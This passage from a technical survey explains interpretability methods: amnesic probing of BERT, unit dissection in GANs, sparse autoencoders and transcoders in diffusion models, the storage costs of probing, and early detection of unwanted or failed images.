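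Two controls tested this explanation. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gave the correct labels of the removed property back to the network and retrained its final layer. If this restored accuracy, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, because the word was visible in the input in this version of the experiment.

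| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

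The probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and giving the part-of-speech labels back restored it fully. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's accuracy.

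The result for phrases applies only to the final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier, and accuracy fell when they hid the words and removed phrase-boundary information from middle layers. Removal can also miss a property that the network uses in a nonlinear form or that later layers restore. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

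#### More precise removal

Repeated removal can destroy a lot of unrelated information. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. For detailed parts of speech, word accuracy fell to 14.6% with targeted removal and to 4.9% with random removal, so this version of the test provides no evidence that BERT used the property.

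They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the labels while distorting the activations less. Removing detailed parts of speech lowered word accuracy to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. This is clearer evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, although the measured effect was much smaller than in the original study.

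#### The same test for image networks

For Sanghavi's vision transformer, an amnesic test would remove all linearly readable depth from the patch vectors at layer 8, run the last four blocks, and measure how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. Later blocks may restore depth from other cues, so a second version of the test should remove it again after each block. If accuracy falls more than it does when random directions are removed, that would be evidence that the classifier uses depth, or something closely tied to it.

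Stable Diffusion is trained to predict noise, so a researcher could remove depth information from its self-attention layers and measure its prediction error on photographs with added noise. Meng and colleagues measured this error after disabling parts of diffusion transformers, but removed whole sets of layer outputs rather than a single property. The error alone might miss a change in layout, because many arrangements of a scene are equally plausible when the input is mostly noise. The researcher would therefore also need to generate complete pictures without the depth information and check whether near objects still hide far ones and floors still recede.

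## Searching activations without a trained, labelled probe

A probe finds only the property it was trained to predict. A depth probe, for example, can't reveal that a generator also represents doors or reflections, and researchers won't collect labels for a property they haven't thought of.

Two methods search activations without a probe trained on labels. One compares each of the network's channels with the output of a ready-made network that labels the objects in a picture. The other trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Both methods use labels only afterwards, to work out what a channel or feature stands for.

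### Matching single channels to objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used the first method on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. A GAN turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass, and is trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The GANs in the study generated scenes such as churches, bedrooms and dining rooms.

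For each picture, a segmentation network marked which pixels belonged to which of 336 object classes, as well as various parts and materials. Bau and colleagues enlarged the activation map of one channel, which they call a unit, to the size of the picture and kept the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. They then measured how well this mask A matched the mask S of each class:

IoU = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

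IoU stands for intersection over union, with both areas totalled over many pictures. It is stricter than Dice. For example, masks of 20 and 25 pixels that share 18 have a Dice score of 0.8 but an IoU of 18/27, or 0.67. In general, Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. This corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.51, well below the 0.84 that saliency probes reached in Stable Diffusion. But a probe can combine all the channels of a layer, whereas this method used a single unit and fitted only its threshold to tables. Of the 512 units in the same layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables, so one unit's score probably understates how much information about tables the layer contains.

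In a network with 14 convolutional layers that generates living-room images, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards most units matched materials, edges and colours.

#### Switching units off and on

To find out whether the units affect the picture, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero, or to a value typical of the object, and let the generator finish. They measured the difference in how much of the object appeared:

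effect = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here s is the object's mask in the new picture, and E is the average over pictures and locations. Objects usually depended on more than one unit, so an optimisation procedure searched for the set of units with the largest effect.

Switching off tree units removed trees from church pictures and left the buildings intact. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are so typical of conference rooms that the generator has not learned to leave them out. Twenty units may also have been too few, given how many units matched tables in the dining-room generator.

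Switching on 20 door units at one location could add a door to a building, in a size and colour that suited it. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door and had a smaller effect on later layers. The units therefore help cause doors, but the surroundings also affect whether one appears.

The method also found units associated with visible flaws, which nobody had labelled. A person could pick out 20 of these units in about ten minutes by looking through the pictures in which each unit was most active. Bau and colleagues switched the 20 units off in pictures where they were highly active, and the FID improved from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

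### How a sparse autoencoder works

Examining units one at a time works badly if the network spreads a property over many channels. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is common, because a network can represent more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* uses a version with this encoder and decoder:

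z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The activation vector h has 1,280 numbers, and z has 5,120, one for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest (10 or 20 in this study). The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …,

where the feature vectors f₁, f₂ and so on are the columns of W_dec. Nearly all the z values are zero, so each location is described by a handful of features.

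Suppose h has only two numbers, b is zero, k is 1 and there are three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, the input (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The third feature alone reconstructs the input exactly, although it doesn't correspond to either channel.

Training minimises

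L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·‖e − ê‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second prevents features from falling permanently out of use. In it, e is h − ĥ, and ê is an attempt to reconstruct e from long-inactive features. The study set α to 1/32. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the z values.

At the first denoising step, with 20 active features and the prompt included, the reconstruction accounted for only 61 to 65% of the variance in the activations, depending on the block. At the middle and last steps, it accounted for 45 to 57%.

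### Naming the features

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher can look at the pictures in which it is most active, ask a language model to summarise what those pictures have in common, or compare the feature's activation map with object masks, as in *GAN Dissection*.

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic names against human ones for the 512 units of one layer. For 201 units, at least half of the human labels shared a word. The automatic method gave high-confidence names to 154 of these units, and for 149 of them most raters accepted the name.

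The five failures came from the choice of pictures. People saw mostly sofas in the 20 pictures that activated one unit most, so they named the unit "sofa", but across 1,000 pictures it was active mostly on ceilings. The automatic method could not confidently name the other 47 units, sometimes because the segmentation network lacked a suitable class. One of these units responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. A depth feature could go unnamed for the same reason, since "far away" is not an object class.

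The segmentation network can also make mistakes. It mislabelled distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator, so units received names such as "sky" and "ground".

Some features will also overlap well with a named object by chance, because comparing 5,120 features with 200 object names gives over a million pairs. A researcher therefore has to test the names on new pictures.

### Layout at the first denoising step

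*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* tested how early such features reveal a picture's layout. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and recorded what three transformer blocks near the bottleneck added to the running sum. Using 200,000 prompts, they trained a separate autoencoder for each block at each of the first, middle and last steps.

To name the features, they generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used ready-made networks to label and outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the intersection over union (IoU) of its activation map and the object's mask was above 0.5, and many features received several names.

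They then predicted where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished picture. At every location, they averaged the word vectors for the names of the most active features. (A word vector is a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists.) The predicted mask consisted of the locations whose average was close enough to the noun's word vector.

At the first step, before the sampler had removed any noise, masks from the U-Net's bottleneck activations had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished picture. The network's estimate of the finished picture at that step, x̂₀, showed no recognisable objects. This result is consistent with the early layout decoded with linear probes in the same generator.

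The IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Marking the whole picture as the object gives an IoU equal to the fraction of the picture the object covers, which could exceed 0.26 for a field or a large building. A stricter test would generate two pictures from the same prompt with different starting latents, then compare the masks predicted for one with the objects in the other. If the score stayed the same, the features would indicate only where such objects usually are.

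#### Moving objects to a chosen quadrant

The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers added an object's features in one quadrant of the bottleneck's grid and subtracted them everywhere else. They repeated this for ten objects and all four quadrants, and used another network to locate the object in the finished picture.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quadrant |
|---|---|
| Early | 80% |
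| Middle | 35% |
| Final | 23% |
| Chance | 25% |

The early stage covered the first 40% of generation, so the result doesn't show that the first step alone controls the layout. The researchers also used a strength setting of 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones, which could explain some of the early advantage. However, the middle edits were strong enough to distort pictures, and they still didn't move the main objects. Chen and colleagues' probe-based edits also failed to move objects late in generation.

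#### Features for fixed positions

Some features were active only in particular corners or along certain lines, whatever the picture showed. The researchers suspect that these are artefacts of training, because an autoencoder that can't find enough meaningful features at a location may use the spare ones to reduce its error.

They may also reflect the position information that Loos and Linhardt found in Stable Diffusion's activations, since learning features for position would help an autoencoder reproduce those activations.

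### Transferring features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the output of four transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo, a generator that can produce a picture in one to four steps. They used 384 million vectors per block, from 1.5 million prompts. The training data came only from one-step generation, but the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well in four-step runs and in 20-step runs of SDXL, the generator that SDXL Turbo was derived from.

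For their main test, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation network located the animals. The researchers then reran the bunny prompt, subtracting some of the bunny's features and adding some of the pig's. Ideally, the new picture would look more like the pig but otherwise change little.

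They repeated this on 296 pairs in nine categories, such as changing an object, its colour or its pose. In every category except deleting objects, autoencoder features balanced making the requested change against preserving the picture better than individual neurons did. The features also did better than a simple method that transferred the whole difference in activations. That method was still highly effective, and the autoencoder's results approached those of the simple method as the researchers transferred more features. The features' main advantage is that a researcher can transfer a few of them without the rest.

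Surkov and colleagues suggest that one block sets the composition, another adds details, and a third adds colour and style. The test supports the last two roles better than the first. Changing features in the supposed composition block by hand had strong effects, but the test rarely selected them, perhaps because both pictures in a pair started from the same noise and had similar prompts, so their compositions hardly differed. A test using pairs with objects in different places would be more informative about image structure.

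### Features averaged over the whole picture

In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram used sparse autoencoders to compare the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They gave the network photographs with an empty prompt and averaged each channel over all locations before training the autoencoders. The resulting features therefore can't show where anything is, but they can still distinguish types of composition. For example, one bottleneck feature was most active on side views of dogs.

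A feature counted as purer if the class labels of its ten most active photographs had a lower standard deviation. On pet photographs, the purest features came from the second decoder block, where Zhan and colleagues had found depth easiest to read. On Caltech-101, whose classes range from elephants to sailing ships, they came from the bottleneck. The measure depends on how the dataset numbers its classes, so two breeds with neighbouring numbers count as more alike than two with distant numbers, whatever the animals look like.

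Kim and colleagues also used labels to train small classifiers on the same layers. These classifiers were most accurate on the second decoder block for both collections. On Caltech-101, the layer with the purest features was therefore not the most useful for classification, though the difference in accuracy was small. The classifiers could use the whole grid of activations, while the autoencoders received only averages, which may explain the disagreement.

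### Left and right in FLUX.1

In its first 19 blocks, FLUX.1 has separate text and image streams that exchange information through attention. *DifFRACT* examines both streams in the first 16 of these blocks. It uses transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a similar set of sparse features, which makes it possible to trace how features in earlier layers contribute to those in later layers.

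Some features in the text stream were active on the words "left" and "right". With the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the "left" feature contributed to a feature for red in the image stream. With the two objects' positions swapped, the "right" feature contributed instead.

They then edited these features on 16 prompts with five random seeds each. People judged the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them.

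| Edit | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken "left" | 10 | Red object in the right half in 39% |
| Weaken "left" | 30 | Red object in the right half in 78% |
| Weaken "left", strengthen "right" | 10 | Red object in the right half in 85% |
| Strengthen "left", weaken "right" | 10 | Composition unchanged in 97.5% |

The last row is a control because it disturbs the same features by the same amount but leaves the red object in the position given in the prompt. The edits worked only in a narrow range of strengths. With the third edit, a strength of 3 changed almost nothing, and a strength of 30 made 59 of the 80 pictures unrecognisable.

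A feature may not have the effect its name suggests. When the prompts asked for five objects, the pictures contained 5.31 on average. Strengthening the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, further from five.

#### No clear spatial features in the image stream

The researchers found no clearly interpretable spatial features in FLUX.1's image stream. Features did reveal the layout of the image in Stable Diffusion, but the two studies were looking for different things. In Stable Diffusion, the location came from where a feature for "apple" or "church" was active on the grid, so no feature had to mean "left". FLUX.1's image stream also has this kind of location information, since its feature for red is active on the red parts of the picture. The text stream has no picture grid, so it needs another way to represent "left", such as a dedicated feature.

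The researchers also inspected only about 2,000 of the roughly 1.6 million features (49,152 in each of 32 transcoders). They did not examine the last three two-stream blocks or the 38 blocks that follow, which process text and image together. Spatial features could exist among the uninspected features or in the unexamined blocks.

### What each method can miss

A labelled probe can find depth even if no feature of a sparse autoencoder represents it. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce as much of the variance in the activations as possible. If depth accounts for 1% of that variance, leaving it out adds only that 1% to the error, and the autoencoders for Stable Diffusion already lost at least 35%. A linear probe could still read depth from the original activations, because it is trained only to predict depth.

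Depth is also an awkward property for a method that allows few active features at each location. Every part of a scene has a depth, so a feature for it would take up one of the 10 or 20 places almost everywhere. The autoencoder may instead learn features for floors, distant hills and blurred backgrounds, each of which contains some information about depth. Applying a linear depth probe with weights w to the reconstruction shows how these could add up:

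w·ĥ = w·b + z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + …

If w·b is 0.2, a floor feature adds 0.5, and a blur feature subtracts 0.3, then the predicted depth is 0.4. The reconstruction contains depth, but a researcher who looks at the features one by one won't find it.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful than probes when nobody knows what to look for or when no labels exist, as with the flaws that Bau and colleagues found by examining units. They can also help separate properties that a probe combines, such as depth and blur. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for blur, the formula above gives that feature's contribution to the prediction.

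A researcher can combine the two methods by training one depth probe on the original activations h, another on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, and a third on the error h − ĥ. If the probe on ĥ does nearly as well as the probe on h, the autoencoder's features contain most of the linearly readable depth information, even if none of their names suggests it. If the probe on ĥ does badly and the probe on the error does well, the autoencoder has left that information out.

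## What the method costs

Training a linear probe takes little computation. Most of the work in a probing study is recording activations, labelling pictures and repeating the process for every layer, step and model.

### Storage in the Stable Diffusion study

At each denoising step, more than half of the numbers in the 16 self-attention layers that Chen and colleagues probed come from the layers with the finest grid:

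| Activations per layer | Layers | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 × 320 | 5 | 6,553,600 |
| 32 × 32 × 640 | 5 | 3,276,800 |
| 16 × 16 × 1280 | 5 | 1,638,400 |
| 8 × 8 × 1280 | 1 | 81,920 |
| Total | 16 | 11,550,720 |

The activations over 15 steps come to 173,260,800 numbers per picture. At 16 bits each, they take up about 347 MB, whereas the finished picture takes up less than 1 MB uncompressed. The activations for all 617 pictures take up about 214 GB, or twice that if the researcher keeps both passes of classifier-free guidance. These totals are calculated from the layer sizes, not taken from the paper.

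The probes themselves need very little storage. Each property has 240 probes, with at most 2,560 weights each. The 480 probes for depth and saliency have 561,600 weights in total, which fit in about 2 MB.

### The search over layers and steps

Training 240 probes takes little compute, but the best score among them can overstate how good that probe is. If all 240 were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.028 too high on average. The real effect is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers and steps have similar activations and their errors tend to go in the same direction.

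Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best-scoring option on separate validation photographs, but they needed a second set of labelled data. Chen and colleagues had only a training set and a test set, but their main results are averages over layers and a trend over 15 steps, and these depend little on one option scoring well by chance. They reported the best layer for the untrained copy of the generator, which if anything made this control look too good.

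To check their VGGT probes against chance, You and colleagues ran a permutation test with 200 shuffles, but such a test can't show that layer 14 is really better than layer 13.

### Labels, new models and access

Besides running TRACER and MiDaS, Chen and colleagues had to screen all 1,000 pictures by hand, and 38% of the pictures then went unused.

Checking every picture by hand becomes impractical in larger studies. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) trained a detector of violent, sexual and other unwanted images on a collection of 76,400 pictures. A vision-language model labelled the pictures, and the researchers checked about 10% of them, mainly those that a second model had labelled differently.

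A probe's weights correspond to particular channels in a particular layer, so a new generator normally needs new recordings and new probes. *FlowGuard* (2026), which also detects unwanted pictures, reports that differences between generators' latent spaces make it hard in practice to reuse a detector. One probe can sometimes work at many steps if it receives the step number as an input, as the depth probe in *DAG* did.

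Prakash and colleagues reuse earlier work in another way, by training a network to translate one model's activations into another's. They used it to transfer a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion to the original. But the translator in their code example has about 640 million weights if it has a single hidden layer, so training a new linear probe takes much less compute.

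Probing requires access to the generator's weights. A closed generator returns only the finished picture, so outside researchers can't record its activations. Chen and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion partly because it was open source. Their findings may also hold for closed generators, but only the companies that run them can check.

### Computation in interventions

Chen and colleagues ran 45 optimisations per picture to move the main object, or 83,475 for the 1,855 edited pictures. The depth edits required another 89,040. The optimisations for each picture have to run in order, because every edit changes the input to later layers.

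Each optimisation takes fairly little compute because the gradient passes only through the linear probe, not back through the U-Net. Generating the pictures again probably took more. The two experiments produced 3,710 edited pictures, nearly four times the original 1,000, and TRACER or MiDaS then had to label each one.

### Ways to save

A researcher rarely needs all 214 GB at once. The table gives the storage for 617 pictures under several alternatives, again by arithmetic.

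| What the researcher keeps | Storage | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and steps | 214 GB | Nothing |
| Three layers of decoder block 2, all steps | 18 GB | Comparison with other layers |
| 64 random locations per layer, all steps | 15 GB | Complete maps |
| Running sums for ridge regression | 0.7 GB | Other losses, larger probes, later inspection |
| Prompts and starting latents | 0.02 GB | Time, because every new experiment repeats the generation |

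Someone who just wants a good depth map from Stable Diffusion can reasonably probe only decoder block 2, since earlier studies found depth easy to read there. But probing one block can't show where in the network depth first becomes readable.

Training on a sample of locations reduces accuracy only slightly, because neighbouring vectors are similar and add little new information. However, small objects may rarely appear in the sample, and scoring a whole mask on the test pictures still requires complete grids of vectors. Similarly, You and colleagues used only every tenth frame of their videos. Zhan and colleagues averaged the activations over each region, which reduced a chair or a wall to one vector but discarded all detail within the region.

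You and colleagues' linear probes, with their penalty on large weights, are a form of *ridge regression*, for which a formula gives the best weights directly:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀd

H has one row for each activation vector, d contains the labels, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The fit requires no step size or repeated passes through the data.

The formula also removes most of the storage. HᵀH is the sum of h·hᵀ over all vectors h, and Hᵀd is the sum of each vector times its label, so the program can add each vector's contribution to both sums and then delete the vector. In a layer with 1,280 channels, HᵀH has 1.6 million entries, however many pictures the study uses. The matrices for all 240 combinations of layer and step take about 743 MB at 32 bits per entry. Shuffling the labels for a permutation test changes only Hᵀd, so it adds little work.

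Fitting the probe with a formula requires a squared-error loss, which gives badly wrong labels more influence than the Huber loss does. Cross-entropy has no closed-form solution, so a saliency probe would have to treat the mask's 0s and 1s as ordinary numbers. Once the program has deleted the activation vectors, the researcher has to generate the images again to train an MLP on them or investigate a strange result.

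Gradient descent can also train on activations as the generator produces them, and it allows any loss and any kind of probe. But it usually needs many passes over the data, and the generator has to run again for each pass. The labels also don't exist yet when the early activations arrive, so the program has to either hold one picture's activations (347 MB) until the run ends or generate each picture twice, first for its label and then for training.

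For very large collections, compression may be the only practical choice. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used 500,000 pictures per generator. Storing Chen and colleagues' full set of layers and steps for that many pictures would take about 173 TB. The study instead recorded one block, resized its grid to 48 × 48, and kept the 48 directions along which the activations varied most. At one grid per picture, this takes about 111 GB for all 500,000. Its researchers saw no noticeable loss in predicting picture quality, but such compression could discard a property that accounts for little of the variation.

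### Stopping unwanted pictures

If the activations at step 5 of 15 show that a picture will fail, stopping there saves two thirds of the denoising. The benefit depends on how many pictures fail and how many good ones the system stops by mistake.

Liu and colleagues' detector, Wukong, reads the activations of SDXL's U-Net at step 10 and ends the run if it predicts unwanted content. Its predictions matched the vision-language model's labels for 94.5% of the pictures in Wukong's own test set and 85.8% of those in I2P, a collection based on real users' prompts. The best text filter on each set, which used only the prompt, reached 76.1% and 74.9%. Prompt filters are at a disadvantage because the same prompt can produce a safe picture from one starting latent and an unsafe one from another.

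The paper doesn't report how often the detector stops safe pictures. On the paper's test set, precision is 94.1%, which would mean that about 6% of the stopped pictures were safe, and recall is 90.6%. The printed F1 score doesn't follow from these two numbers, so they may be averages over categories. If half of the test pictures were unsafe, the precision and recall imply that the detector stops 5.7% of safe pictures. In a service where only 1% of pictures are unsafe, 86% of the stops would then be false alarms.

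The time savings also depend on how common unwanted pictures are. Based on the component times that Liu and colleagues report, a 50-step run that is stopped early takes about 24% of the usual time, while the check adds 1.6% to every run that continues. The detector therefore has to stop more than about one run in 50 to save time overall. It could still be worthwhile below that rate if it replaces a slower check of the finished picture.

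### Stopping failed pictures

Failures to follow the prompt are much more common. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all of them in only 30.6% of pictures. Their system, HEaD+, predicts partway through generation whether each object will appear, and restarts with a new latent if an object seems to be missing. It uses a decoded preview of the finished picture and the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each location draws on a word.

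| Step (of 50) | Missing objects detected | Present objects reported missing | Complete four-object pictures stopped | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 9.8% | 34% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 30.0% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 6.6% | 24% | 14.2% |

The fourth column is calculated on the assumption that errors on different objects are independent. The system finishes a good picture only if it recognises all four objects, so a 9.8% error rate per object makes it stop about a third of the good pictures. Stopping early still saves the most time, because each wrongly stopped picture wastes only a few steps.

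The reported time savings of 37.7% come from a simulation that is unrealistic in two ways. It treats every failed picture as if all four objects were missing, which makes failures easier to catch. It also counts a full run for each good picture stopped by mistake, although the system would have stopped that run at step 5. Correcting both gives savings of about 23% if every failed picture lacks one object, and 52% if every failed picture lacks all four. The reported figure is therefore plausible, but the simulation leaves out the detector's own running time.

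A second version of HEaD+ also predicts each object's centre and checks relations such as "left of". Among Stable Diffusion 2's pictures that contained both objects, the share with the right relation rose from 43.0% to 55.8% with this check.

#### Activations or a preview

Most of HEaD+'s accuracy comes from the preview. At step 25, detection of missing objects fell from 77.0% to 74.8% without the attention maps, and to 62.4% without the preview. Relying on the preview may also explain why the detector, trained only on Stable Diffusion 2, improved results on other generators without retraining. But the preview has to be decoded first, which takes about as long as three denoising steps in Liu and colleagues' timings for SDXL. *FlowGuard* also reports that ordinary filters perform close to random guessing on unfinished pictures.

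Several systems avoid decoding. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) applies a small classifier to the noise that the U-Net predicts, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to the estimated clean latent. Both inputs are far smaller than the activations and can be obtained without a hook. They may work better for detecting objects or content than for estimating depth, which linear probes predict far less accurately from the autoencoder than from the U-Net.

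*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the quality of the finished picture from early cross-attention maps alone. Its reported AUC for separating good pictures from bad ones is above 0.9 on generators including SDXL, FLUX and Qwen-Image. An earlier method took much more compute because it decoded the unfinished picture and had a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model judge it.

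#### Choosing among several starts

Instead of stopping bad pictures one at a time, *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* starts five pictures per prompt, reads their activations after 20% of the steps, and finishes only the most promising one. If N is the number of pictures started, K the number finished and η the fraction of steps before the choice, the cost relative to finishing all of them is

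η + (1 − η)·K/N = 0.2 + 0.8 · 1/5 = 0.36.

This is the source of the paper's 64% saving. A user who would otherwise generate only one picture uses more computation, because 36% of five runs is 1.8 runs.

On Stable Diffusion 2, using the probe raised the average score from ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, from 0.49 to 1.59. The 0.49 is the average of all five pictures. Finishing all five and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score would do at least as well as the probe, so the method's advantage is that it takes less computation.

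The size of the gain is also uncertain. On FLUX.1, the chosen picture scored 1.79 with five starts in the main experiment but only about 1.36 with ten starts in another, although the average scores without selection were similar (0.92 and 0.95). Choosing from ten starts should give a higher score than choosing from five, and the paper doesn't explain why the score was lower.

Training the probe required 500,000 finished pictures for each generator. The method saves 3.2 runs per prompt compared with finishing all five pictures, so it has to handle about 156,000 prompts to save as many runs as it took to generate its training data. That is realistic for a large image service but not for most research projects.
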